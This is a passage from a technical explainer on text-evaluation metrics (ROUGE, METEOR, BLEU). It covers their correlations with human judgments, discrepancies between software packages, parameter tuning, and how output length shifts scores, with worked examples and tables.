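| One document, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
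| One document, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| The same, without stopwords | 14 | 29 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The 2002 single-document correlations are high, but they don't show which version of ROUGE is best. Even ROUGE-9, which counts only sequences of nine words, reached 0.97. If such an unsuitable measure does almost as well as the others, the systems were probably easy to rank, perhaps because a few were much worse than the rest.

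The results for summaries of several documents are weaker. Lin suggests that about 30 judged summaries per system may be too few for stable human scores. The correlation of 0.48 for ROUGE-1 is below 0.53, Lin's threshold for statistical significance with 14 systems. Removing stopwords, common words such as "the" and "of", raised the correlation to 0.86, presumably because matches on those words reveal little about content. But removing them lowered ROUGE-1's correlation from 0.96 to 0.90 on the ten-word summaries, and Owczarzak and colleagues later found that it often reduced agreement with human judgments on NIST data from 2008 to 2011. They chose ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as their standard, with stopwords kept.

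In Lin's tables, ROUGE-L has exactly the same correlation with or without stopwords in every task. Deleting common words should change the LCS, so this version of the package probably did not apply stopword removal to ROUGE-L.

Additional references helped somewhat. For the 2003 multi-document summaries, using four references instead of one raised ROUGE-2 from 0.69 to 0.79 but left ROUGE-1 at 0.58.

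All these correlations are with coverage, which leaves out much of what makes a summary good. Graham points out that a summary with its units in reverse order would get the same coverage score as the original, so a metric that scored the two differently would correlate less well with coverage. Testing metrics against a recall-based human score can also favour recall-based metrics. The DUC results are good evidence that ROUGE can track coverage for single documents, but they provide little evidence about readability.

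### From recall to F1

Neural summarizers, which became common after 2015, determine the length of their own output. In *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) explained that recall "unfairly favors longer summaries" when there is no length limit, but that using different limits for different datasets makes results hard to compare. They instead used F1 on the full text, since its precision component penalizes extra words.

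The same paper still used recall for the DUC data, where the official score was based on only the first 75 bytes of a summary. Stopping early could only lower that score, so Nallapati and colleagues made their model write exactly 30 words each time. On their other datasets, the model's summaries could vary in length, and they reported F1.

F1 created a different problem for systems that copy whole sentences. *SummaRuNNer* (Nallapati, Zhai and Zhou, 2016) always selected three sentences from each news article, and the paper noted that this gave high recall at the expense of precision. It suggested that adjusting the summary length might raise F1.

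Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) write in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* that other researchers on neural summarization adopted F1 "without further discussion". The paper's experiments show that F1 also depends on length, though in a more complex way than recall does.

Switching from recall to F1 can reverse a comparison. The padded committee output scores higher than the truncated one on ROUGE-1 recall (1.00 to 0.60) but lower on ROUGE-1 F1 (0.67 to 0.75). A "ROUGE-1 score" from 2004 may therefore measure something different from one from 2020.

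Graham counted 192 versions of ROUGE. They differ in which of eight ways of matching they use, whether they apply stemming, whether they include stopwords, whether they score by precision, recall or F1, and whether they average by mean or median. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, found that most papers report F1 for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, a choice with no empirical basis. DUC had used recall for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-SU4 from 2005. Every paper that introduced a new summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used no other metric.

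### Settings that change the score

Most researchers now run ROUGE through one of many packages that imitate or call Lin's original Perl script, in its version 1.5.5. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, measured how much the settings matter. The test used Lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of a news article, on CNN/Daily Mail, a dataset with human-written highlights as references. The table shows the change from the script's F1 score with default settings, on a scale of 0 to 100:

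| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemming | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Stopwords removed | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Sentences split at every full stop | none | none | −3.44 |
| No sentence splitting | none | none | −11.17 |
| Recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| *Average gap between the top five models* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

Almost every change is larger than the typical gap between leading models.

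Stemming cuts off word endings so that related forms match. It would turn "killed" into "kill" and raise Lin's first candidate to a perfect score, while the ROUGE-L of "the gunman kill police" would stay at 0.5. Packages differ in whether they stem by default. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing about cited papers, found substantially higher ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores with the package files2rouge than with Hugging Face's, and traced the difference to stemming.

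The default can also change between versions. Files2rouge had no stemming before October 2019, then offered it as an option, and made it the default in August 2020. Grusky concludes that the language model BART was apparently evaluated without stemming, so running the current package would not reproduce its scores. BART's published ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail is 44.16, while PEGASUS, a rival model evaluated with stemming, has 44.17. If stemming raises BART's score about as much as it raises Lead-3's, BART would be more than a point ahead if both were scored with stemming.

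The effect of stopword removal depends on the list of stopwords. The original list has about 600 words, including the names of days and months, so using it would delete "friday" from the committee sentence, and the score would not reflect a mistake about the day. Google's *ROUGE score*, a Python package, omits the option, partly because of such words and partly because the list has no clear licence.

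Google's package also has two versions of ROUGE-L. rougeL treats the whole summary as a single sequence, while rougeLsum splits it at line breaks and computes Lin's union LCS. A researcher who wants the original score for a summary of several sentences needs rougeLsum, with line breaks between the sentences. Grusky's test found a large drop without sentence splitting, so choosing the wrong version can cause a large error.

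Some discrepancies between ROUGE implementations are harder to explain. Ganesan's *ROUGE 2.0* (2018) reported that the Perl script seemed to add one to all counts for bigrams and longer sequences, and Ganesan left this out of a new Java version. In *Macquarie University at BioASQ 6b* (2018), an entry in a biomedical question-answering contest, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores were generally lower with a Python package than with the Perl script. The paper advises researchers to always name the implementation they use.

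### Grusky's audit of papers and packages

Few researchers follow that advice. Grusky searched about 100,000 machine learning papers published up to the end of 2022 and found 2,834 that computed ROUGE. Only 35% cited a software package, 5% listed the settings, and 12% released code that included a usable ROUGE evaluation. Under a lenient standard that a paper could meet through its text or its code, 20% gave enough information to repeat the calculation.

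Grusky compares this figure with the 39% of psychology studies that one large project managed to replicate, but that project reran the experiments, while Grusky checked only whether papers included the necessary information. A paper with complete information could still fail a rerun, so the comparison may overstate how reproducible ROUGE scores are. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) reran published models and came within 0.5 ROUGE points of the reported score only once. It also found that papers rarely documented how they had filtered their data, so software was not the only cause of the discrepancies.

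Grusky also compared 17 packages with the original script on about 13,000 Lead-3 summaries. Only one gave the correct scores throughout, and it came bundled with an incorrect version with the same name. Of the papers that cited a package, 76% cited one with errors. Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers used faulty software, assuming the same rate among papers that cited no package.

Grusky counted any difference from the original script as an error, so the packages described as faulty vary widely. The percentages show how many summaries were affected, not how large the differences were. Without stemming, Google's package matched the script on every summary for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. With stemming, it differed on 14% of summaries for ROUGE-1 and 6% for ROUGE-2. Its default ROUGE-L differed on 97%, but its rougeLsum matched on every summary without stemming. Several other packages differed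 from the script on nearly every summary for all three scores.

Most image captioning researchers use a Microsoft package that mistakenly computes ROUGE-L with β = 1.2 instead of 1, which gives recall 59% of the weight. The package's version history indicates that the programmer confused two options of the Perl script and took the 1.2 from the setting for ROUGE-W. On Lead-3 summaries, this weighting raised ROUGE-L by 1.21 points. Caption scores from this package are comparable with each other, but not with ROUGE-L scores from elsewhere.

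To show how much software alone could raise a score, Grusky compared Lead-3, renamed "Rogue-3", with the best published models. Lead-3's correct ROUGE-1 score is 40.34, and the best model, BRIO, scored 47.78. Rogue-3 scored 73.89 with the same summaries as Lead-3, because the popular package Grusky used had a bug that made it treat every character as a word.

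## METEOR: word alignment, weighted recall and the fragmentation penalty

METEOR links words in the candidate with words in the reference, then uses those links to score precision, recall and word order. Banerjee and Lavie designed it to correct four faults they saw in BLEU:

- BLEU leaves out recall, and they did not think the brevity penalty made up for this.
- It measures grammar and word order only indirectly, through longer n-grams.
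- It counts shared n-grams without settling which candidate word corresponds to which reference word, so it can credit false matches, especially between common words such as "the".
- Its geometric mean often reduces the score of a single sentence to zero.

The last fault mattered to Banerjee and Lavie because they wanted to score individual sentences. A metric that is accurate for single sentences is more likely to detect small differences between systems.

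### Aligning the words

An alignment is a set of links between candidate words and reference words, with no word in more than one link. METEOR builds it in three stages:

1. It links identical words.
2. It links any remaining words that have the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers".
3. It links any remaining words that are synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

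The 2005 version of METEOR gives a synonym as much credit as an identical word. The third stage, which matches synonyms, ignores context, so two words match if any sense of one shares a WordNet synonym group with any sense of the other.

At each stage, the program chooses the largest possible set of links, breaking ties in favor of the set with the fewest crossings. Two links cross if the lines between their words would cross when the sentences are written one above the other. A link from candidate position i to reference position j crosses a link from k to l when (i − k)(j − l) is negative.

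Banerjee and Lavie give the example of the candidate "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". All six candidate words match, but "the" occurs twice in each sentence, so METEOR can align the sentences in two ways. Matching the two occurrences in order produces no crossings, while swapping them produces seven. METEOR therefore uses the first alignment.

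### From the alignment to a score

The candidate has six words, the reference has seven, and six match:

- P = 6/6 = 1
- R = 6/7 = 0.857
- Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P) = 8.57 / 9.86 = 0.870

Next, the program groups the matched words into chunks, runs of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both sentences. The missing "then" splits the match into two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience". The fragmentation penalty and the final score are:

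- penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³ = 0.5 × (2/6)³ = 0.019
- score = Fmean × (1 − penalty) = 0.870 × 0.981 = 0.853

Most of the loss comes from recall. The missing word lowers Fmean by 0.13, while the resulting gap between the chunks lowers the score by less than 0.02. The choice of alignment can matter more than the gap. If the alignment swapped the two "the"s, there would be five chunks and the score would be only 0.62.

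To score a whole test set, METEOR adds up the matches, chunks and lengths across all sentences, then applies the same formulas to the totals.

For the five outputs about the committee's budget, the 2005 formula gives these scores, counting only identical words as matches:

| Output | P | R | Fmean | Chunks | Penalty | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.624 |
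| Padded | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.909 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.909 |
| Reordered | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| Paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 2 | 0.019 | 0.589 |
| False statement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.895 |

The padded output scores much higher than the truncated one, even though half of the padded output matches nothing and the truncated one contains no wrong words. The paraphrase scores lowest, but it would score almost 1 if METEOR's synonym stage recognised all four replacements as synonyms.

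### The penalty on long and short texts

The penalty is 0.5/L³, where L is the average chunk length in words. It reaches its maximum of 50% when no two matched words are adjacent and in order, so every chunk is one word long. It drops to 6% for an average of two words and to less than 2% for three. The reordered sentence has two chunks, of four and six words, so it loses 0.4% of its score.

Short texts are a problem because a chunk can't be longer than the text. A correct one-word answer has one match and one chunk, so it gets the maximum penalty and scores 0.5, less than the paraphrase in the table above. A perfect two-word answer scores 0.94 and a perfect three-word answer 0.98. This hardly matters for news translation, but it seriously distorts scores in question answering, where many correct answers are a single name or number.

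Since December 2006, the official Perl program by Banerjee, Lavie and Agarwal (2004) has set the fragmentation penalty to zero for identical texts. It does this when every word in both texts matches and there is only one chunk, so a correct one-word answer scores 1. Because the program checks only the counts, a one-word answer that matches by its stem also scores 1.

The exception creates a sharp drop for answers that are almost identical to the reference. If the reference is "budget" and the candidate is "the budget", the texts don't match completely, so the full penalty applies. With the program's English settings, the score falls from 1 to 0.60. The exception also fails for whole test sets. Suppose a system answers 100 one-word questions correctly. Each answer scores 1, but the totals are 100 matches and 100 chunks. The exception applies only when there is a single chunk, so the score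 for the whole set is 0.72.

### Which parts of METEOR help

Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR's components separately on the Chinese-English translations and on six systems' translations of 664 Arabic sentences. Each sentence had four references, and two judges rated each translation for adequacy and fluency. The table shows Pearson's r between the scores and the average ratings. The segment-level figures are averages of the correlations for each system.

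| Score | System level, Chinese | Segment level, Chinese | Segment level, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.817 | – | – |
| Unigram precision | 0.752 | 0.286 | 0.287 |
| Unigram recall | 0.941 | 0.320 | 0.334 |
| F1 | 0.948 | – | – |
| Fmean | 0.952 | 0.327 | 0.340 |
| METEOR | 0.964 | 0.331 | 0.347 |

By far the largest difference is between precision and recall. At the system level, recall alone does much better than BLEU, with a correlation of 0.941, and the rest of METEOR adds only 0.023. Of that gain, 0.004 comes from increasing the weight on recall from one half to nine tenths, and 0.012 comes from the penalty. Such small differences mean little with seven systems. The standard 95% confidence interval for recall's correlation runs from 0.65 to 0.99.

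The segment-level results, based on thousands of translations, show the same pattern. Recall accounts for about three quarters of the improvement from precision to the full metric. The penalty adds only 0.004 to the correlation for Chinese and 0.007 for Arabic, as expected, since it usually lowers the score by only a few per cent.

Another test varied the kinds of match METEOR allowed:

| Matches allowed | Chinese | Arabic |
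|---|---|---|
| Identical words | 0.293 | 0.312 |
| Identical words and stems | 0.318 | 0.329 |
| Identical words, stems and synonyms | 0.331 | 0.347 |

Stems and synonyms together add 0.038 for Chinese and 0.035 for Arabic, many times what the penalty adds. The precision and recall scores in the component test also used stems and synonyms, while BLEU used neither, so some of METEOR's advantage over BLEU may come from its more flexible matching. Flexible matching can't explain all of it, because unigram precision with the same matching did worse than BLEU. But unigram precision also lacks BLEU's brevity penalty and longer n-grams, so the comparison with BLEU doesn't isolate the effect of recall.

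METEOR's heavy weight on recall came from earlier experiments by Lavie, Sagae and Jayaraman (2004). In *The significance of recall in automatic metrics for MT evaluation*, they found that scores agreed best with human judgments when almost all the weight was on recall. They also found that stemming significantly improved BLEU, which suggests that some of METEOR's gains did not require a new metric.

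### Tunable parameters

The numbers in the 2005 formula came from informal experiments. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, replaced them with three parameters:

- Fmean = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)
- penalty = γ × (chunks / matches)^β

Here α is the share of the weight that goes to recall, γ is the maximum penalty, and β determines how quickly the penalty falls as the chunks get longer. This β is unrelated to the one in the general F-measure. The 2005 formula has α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5.

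Lavie and Agarwal searched for the parameter values that made METEOR's scores agree best with human ratings of Arabic-English translations from 2003, then tested them on translations from 2004. Tuning lowered all three values. Tuning for fluency gave a higher γ (0.38) than tuning for adequacy (0.21), which makes sense because fluency is closely tied to word order.

The improvement from tuning was statistically significant but small on the 2004 data. Parameters tuned to the sum of adequacy and fluency raised the correlation with that sum from 0.570 to 0.578. Parameters tuned to fluency alone raised it slightly more, to 0.582, and also predicted adequacy better than the parameters tuned to adequacy. The correlation therefore doesn't depend much on the exact parameter values.

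Researchers later retuned METEOR to other kinds of human judgment. The last three columns show the penalty when the chunks average one, two or five words:

| English settings | α | β | γ | 1 word | 2 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 formula | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Adequacy and fluency, 2007 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Rankings, 2008 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
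| Editing effort, 2010 | 0.65 | 1.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Rankings, versions 1.3 and 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The best weight for recall depends on what the judges are doing, so METEOR's original nine-to-one weighting of recall over precision doesn't suit every task. Lavie and Denkowski (2009), in *The METEOR metric for automatic evaluation of machine translation*, tuned METEOR to judges' rankings of competing translations and concluded that recall drove the rankings almost entirely. The 2010 settings predict how many edits a person needs to give a translation the same meaning as the reference. This task favours a more even balance between precision and recall, probably because an editor has to delete surplus words as well as insert missing ones.

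The penalty changed even more than the weight on recall. Denkowski's *Meteor 1.5* gives sample output for a translation system whose matched words form chunks of 2.3 words on average. With the current English settings, the penalty is 0.51 and the final score is 0.32. With the same precision and recall, the 2005 parameters would give a penalty of 0.04 and a score of 0.62. The reordered committee sentence scores 0.996 with the 2005 parameters, 0.93 with those from 2007 and 0.57 with the current ones.

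The current settings lower every score and also give word order more influence on how METEOR ranks systems. Lengthening the chunks from two words to five raises the score by 6% with the 2005 parameters but by 18% with the current ones.

Lavie and Agarwal also tuned METEOR for French, German and Spanish, using small sets of ratings and no separate test data. The best values were quite different from the English ones. They reported β = 0.5 and γ = 0.75 for German, and β = 1 and γ = 0.98 for Spanish. The Perl program by Banerjee and colleagues has the German and Spanish values the other way round. Either the article or the program is wrong, so German and Spanish scores may not have used the intended settings.

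### Paraphrases and content words

*Extending the METEOR Machine Translation Evaluation Metric to the Phrase Level* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2010) made the next major changes to METEOR's matching. It allowed phrases of different lengths to match if a database lists them as paraphrases, and it gave each kind of match its own weight, so a synonym no longer had to count as much as an identical word.

The new program also chooses alignments differently. It considers all kinds of match at once, covers as many words as possible, and then chooses the alignment with the fewest chunks instead of the fewest crossings. The candidate "the new budget" shows why this is better. Its "the" could match either "the" in the committee sentence without creating a crossing, but only the second is next to "new budget". With the 2005 parameters, the penalty is 0.02 if METEOR picks the second "the" and 0.15 if it picks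 the first.

The paraphrases come from translated texts. If two English phrases are both translations of the same foreign phrase, they may mean the same thing. Denkowski and Lavie (2010), in *METEOR-NEXT and the METEOR Paraphrase Tables*, estimated the probability that phrase e₂ paraphrases phrase e₁ by adding up the possible routes through foreign phrases f:

P(e₂ | e₁) = Σ P(f | e₁) × P(e₂ | f)

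For instance, if e₁ translates to a French phrase half the time, and a fifth of that phrase's translations are e₂, the phrase adds 0.1 to the pair's total. Denkowski and Lavie discarded pairs with a total below 0.01, along with phrases made up only of very common words. This left about 6.2 million English pairs.

With paraphrase matching, METEOR agreed with slightly more of the judges' preferences between translations in all five languages tested. Agreement rose from 61.9% to 62.9% for English and from 55.0% to 57.6% for German. However, these gains were measured on the same judgments used to tune the metric. Adding a kind of match with an adjustable weight is likely to improve the fit to such data even if it is of little real use.

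Some of the paraphrases are inaccurate or work only in particular contexts. Denkowski and Lavie argue that these do little harm, because a system would gain undeserved credit only if its mistake happened to match an obscure false paraphrase of the reference. They found that the vast majority of paraphrase matches in real output were valid.

Denkowski and Lavie (2011), in *Meteor 1.3*, removed pairs in which one phrase contained the other, since many of these differed only by extra words. They also introduced a parameter, δ, which gives content words weight δ and function words, such as "the" and "of", weight 1 − δ in both precision and recall. They classed a word as a function word if it made up at least a thousandth of a large collection of text, which gave 93 words for English.

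For English, δ is 0.75, so a content word counts three times as much as a function word. Suppose the reference is "the budget". The candidates "a budget" and "the panel" each have one matching word, so both would have a precision of 0.5 in the 2005 version. With δ, "a budget" gets 0.75 and "the panel" gets 0.25. The English match weights are 1 for identical words, 0.8 for synonyms, and 0.6 for stems and paraphrases.

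Denkowski and Lavie tuned the metric on rankings from WMT 2009 and tested it on separate rankings from 2010. Kendall's τ for English rose to 0.343, from 0.320 with the previous version. It also rose for French and Spanish but fell for Czech and German. They attributed the declines to overfitting on data from few systems. They also released a version that weights precision and recall equally, for use in training translation systems.

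Version 1.5, released in 2014, kept the English settings. Its main addition was support for languages with no human judgments to tune on. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) pooled more than 100,000 judgments from eight language directions to find a single set of parameters. These still favour recall (α = 0.70), but the fragmentation penalty is milder, with a maximum of 0.3. The function words and paraphrases for a new language come from the same translated texts that developers use to build a translation system.

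Russian and Hindi provided a fair test because the tuning data included neither. The universal version reached a segment-level τ of 0.128 for Russian and 0.264 for Hindi, compared with 0.068 and 0.227 for BLEU. Language support is still uneven, since METEOR matches synonyms only in English.

### Which version common libraries use

Many researchers run METEOR through Python libraries, and the two most convenient ones use the 2005 parameters. Krishna's NLTK version (*Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*) defaults to α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5. It doesn't match paraphrases or weight content words, and it has no exception for identical texts, so a correct one-word answer scores 0.5. Hugging Face (2020) calls the NLTK function with the same parameters and averages the sentence scores, whereas the original METEOR calculates a system's score from its total counts.

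NLTK also aligns words differently from the 2005 algorithm. Its documentation describes choosing the alignment with the fewest crossings, but the code works backwards from the end of the candidate and links each word to the last available match in the reference. This affects the documentation's own example, the better translation of the sentence about the military in the original BLEU paper. The reference begins "It is a guide to action that ensures that the military" and ends "will forever heed Party commands".

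The reference contains "the" once, before "military", while the candidate contains it three times. NLTK links the reference's "the" to the last one in the candidate, before "party", which breaks up the phrase "ensures that the military". The 12 matches fall into six chunks and the score is 0.694. Linking it to the candidate's "the" before "military" would give four chunks and a score of 0.727.

The synonym stage also has a fault: after stem matching, NLTK looks up the stems in WordNet instead of the original words. The stem of "automobile" is "automobil", which isn't in WordNet, so NLTK fails to match "automobile" with "car". This affects any word whose stem isn't itself a word, and it removes some of the benefit that Banerjee and Lavie found from synonyms.

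Captioning researchers generally use the later version. A widely copied Python wrapper by Chen runs the official Java program, version 1.5, with its English settings and text normalisation, which standardises punctuation and spelling variants so that "U.S.-based" matches "US based". The audio caption evaluation library aac-metrics also calls the Java program and keeps its default parameters unless the user supplies others (*Source code for aac_metrics.functional.meteor*).

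The published formula for version 1.5 makes no exception for identical texts. With its English settings, a correct one-word caption would score 0.4, even lower than in 2005, unless the software makes the same exception as the Perl program. An unbroken ten-word match would lose 38% of its score, compared with 0.05% under the 2005 formula. A METEOR score from a captioning paper is therefore not comparable with one from NLTK or Hugging Face, even for the same captions and references.

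## How output length changes each score

The truncated committee sentence stops after six of the reference's ten words. The padded one has all ten, plus another ten that match nothing. Which of them scores higher depends on the metric:

| Score | Truncated | Padded | Surplus words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | exp(1 − 10/6) = 0.513 | (10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 × 7/17)^(1/4) = 0.456 | 7 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 6/10 = 0.60 | 10/10 = 1.00 | no limit |
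| ROUGE-1 F1 | 2 × 6/(6 + 10) = 0.75 | 2 × 10/(20 + 10) = 0.67 | 6 |
| METEOR (2005) | 0.625 × 0.998 = 0.624 | 0.909 × 0.9995 = 0.909 | 60 |

BLEU and F1 score the truncated output higher than the padded one, while recall and METEOR score the padded one higher. The last column gives the most unmatched words a system could append to the complete sentence and still outscore the truncated output.

The next table extends the comparison to other lengths. Outputs shorter than the reference contain only matching words, and longer outputs contain the whole reference followed by extra words. The BLEU figures for long outputs are approximate.

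| Output length | BLEU | Recall | F1 | METEOR before its penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the reference | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Half | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Double | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Four times | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

F1 gives the same score to an output half as long as the reference and one twice as long. BLEU scores the short output lower than the long one, and METEOR scores it much lower.

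BLEU's scores for the short outputs are even lower than their recall, although Papineni and colleagues introduced the brevity penalty as a substitute for recall. This follows from the inequality eᵗ ≥ 1 + t. Setting t = r/c − 1 gives exp(r/c − 1) ≥ r/c, and taking reciprocals gives exp(1 − r/c) ≤ c/r. If every word of a short output matches, c/r is its recall, so the penalty lowers the score at least as much as recall would. But when many words are wrong, the penalty lowers the score less than recall would, because it depends only on length. Ten wrong words in place of the committee sentence would have zero recall but no brevity penalty.

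### When another word raises the score

Suppose a candidate has c words, m of which match words in a reference of r words. One more word added to the candidate would have probability q of matching a reference word that is still unmatched.

- **Recall** rises by q/r on average, so any q above zero helps.
- **Precision** goes from m/c to an expected (m + q)/(c + 1). This is an improvement only if q is greater than m/c, the current precision.
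- **F1** goes from 2m/(c + r) to an expected 2(m + q)/(c + r + 1). This is an improvement if q is greater than m/(c + r), which is half the current F1.
- **METEOR's Fmean** is 10m/(c + 9r), and the same steps show that the word helps if q is greater than Fmean/10.

Adding a word to the truncated output raises expected F1 if the word's probability of matching the reference is above 0.375, and raises expected Fmean if that probability is above 0.0625. It cannot raise precision, which is already perfect.

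Researchers have proved similar results for classification, where a program decides which items to label as positive. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, showed that the best strategy is to label an item as positive when its probability of being positive is at least half the highest achievable F1. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) covers other weightings of precision and recall, for which the threshold is at most 1/(1 + β²), or one tenth with METEOR's original β of 3.

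Under the F1 rule, a weak system benefits from writing more. A system with an F1 of 0.8 should leave out words with less than a 40% chance of matching, while one with an F1 of 0.3 should include any word with more than a 15% chance. Lipton and colleagues also proved that a classifier with no information maximizes expected F1 by labelling every item positive. This doesn't fully carry over to text, because clipping lets each reference word match only once. As the output uses up the reference, q falls, and eventually more words lower F1 even for a system that picks them at random.

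METEOR's fragmentation penalty raises the threshold for a matching word that isn't adjacent to the earlier matches. If the truncated output continued with "friday" instead of "on", the match would start a new chunk. Under the 2005 parameters, the threshold probability rises only from 0.063 to 0.067. Under the current English parameters, with all words weighted equally, it rises from 0.10 to 0.23. The newer versions of METEOR therefore reward speculative extra words less than the original formula.

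### Unmatched words can raise BLEU

BLEU can reward a word that has no chance of matching. The truncated output is too short, so each extra word reduces its brevity penalty, and at first this outweighs the loss of precision:

| Unmatched words added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean n-gram precision | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
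| BLEU | 0.513 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.526 | 0.517 | 0.462 |

Two meaningless words lift the score from 0.513 to 0.530, and even with four the score is slightly higher than at the start.

Adding an unmatched word can also raise BLEU across a whole test set. An unmatched word at the end of a sentence adds one n-gram of each length to BLEU's denominators. If the total output length c is below the total reference length r, the logarithm of the brevity penalty rises by about r/c², while the logarithm of each precision falls by about 1/cₙ, where cₙ is the total number of n-grams of that length in the output. BLEU increases if r/c² is larger than the average of the four values of 1/cₙ.

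Any system whose translations are 10% too short can raise its BLEU score by adding arbitrary words to the ends of its sentences, because the gain from a smaller brevity penalty outweighs the loss in n-gram precision. This doesn't depend on how many n-grams match. With sentences of 25 words, the effect stops when the output reaches about 94% of the reference length. It would continue up to the full reference length if the output contained as many 2-, 3- and 4-grams as words, but it contains somewhat fewer.

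### Long translations can offset short ones

BLEU adds up lengths and matches over the whole test set, so the score for a set can be higher than the score for any sentence in it. Suppose a test set consists of the truncated and padded outputs, each with the committee sentence as its reference. The outputs have 26 words in total and the references have 20, so there is no brevity penalty. The pooled precisions are 16/26, 14/24, 12/22 and 10/20, which give a BLEU score of 0.559. Scored separately, the truncated output gets 0.513 and the padded output gets 0.456.

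The same effect explains why the mixed Arabic-English system tested by Chiang and colleagues beat the separately trained ones only on the combined test. In their results, the length ratio is the output length divided by the reference length:

| Test text | Mixed system: BLEU | Length ratio | Separate systems: BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 47.9 | 1.14 | 51.1 | 0.98 |
| Weblogs | 16.3 | 0.87 | 16.8 | 0.95 |
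| Both | 31.5 | 0.97 | 30.4 | 0.96 |

The mixed system wrote about 1.35 English words for each Arabic word in both genres. The news references had between 1.30 and 1.37, but the weblog references had 1.52. The system's weblog translations get a brevity penalty of about 0.86 when scored alone, but a milder one of 0.97 when scored together with its long news translations. The system also put more of its words into news, the easier genre, which raised its pooled precision.

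METEOR gave the longer translations higher scores in both genres. On news, it scored the mixed system 2.2 points higher, while BLEU scored it 3.2 points lower. On weblogs, METEOR scored the mixed system 0.8 points lower. Because the lengths and the training both differed, the experiment can't separate the effect of length on METEOR from a real difference in quality, but METEOR's weight on recall would produce this pattern.

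Pooling lengths can also distort the result of a significance test. In the sign test, a researcher replaces one sentence at a time in system A's output with system B's version and counts how often BLEU goes up or down. Chiang and colleagues applied it to two versions of a system with BLEU scores of 29.6 and 29.3. The first version's output was slightly longer than the references and the second's slightly shorter. Each version came out significantly better than the other. When system A's output is longer than the references, replacing one sentence with a shorter one brings no brevity penalty, even though replacing every sentence would.

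Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2009) describe how CWMT2008, a Chinese machine translation evaluation, used the stricter penalty, which caps each sentence's length. They report that it resolved the problem at the sentence level. BLEU still isn't an average of sentence scores, because the precisions are still pooled. With the cap, the truncated and padded outputs together score 0.436, now lower than either scores separately.

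### Longer summaries usually score higher

ROUGE researchers switched from recall to F1 so that long summaries would no longer have an advantage. Sun and colleagues tested whether this worked by generating summaries of different lengths with the same systems. On the CNN/Daily Mail test set, they built summaries of 50 to 300 words from each article's opening sentences, from random sentences, or with TextRank, which picks the sentences most similar to the rest of the article. They also forced a neural summarizer, the Pointer-Generator, to write summaries of various lengths, up to about 150 words.

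As expected, recall kept rising with length and precision kept falling. F1 rose steeply and then declined gradually. No system improved its F1 by going beyond 100 words, but most neural systems then in use wrote far less. The 16 systems in the paper's main comparison averaged between 43 and 85 words, where F1 was still rising. Their ROUGE-1 F1 scores were mostly near 0.4, so by the rule above, an added word needed only about a 20% chance of matching to raise F1.

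Random selection measures how much length contributes by itself. Its ROUGE-1 F1 rose from 0.245 at 43 words to 0.296 at 85, a gain of five points on the usual scale of 100. Sun and colleagues therefore proposed dividing each system's F1 by the score of random selection at the same average length:

| System | Words | F1 | Random F1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences (Lead-3) | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.35 |
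| Pointer-Generator that discourages repetition | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.40 |
| Neural sentence extraction | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.38 |
| The same, with sentences compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.47 |
| TextRank, 70-word limit | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.26 |
| TextRank, 50-word limit | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.33 |

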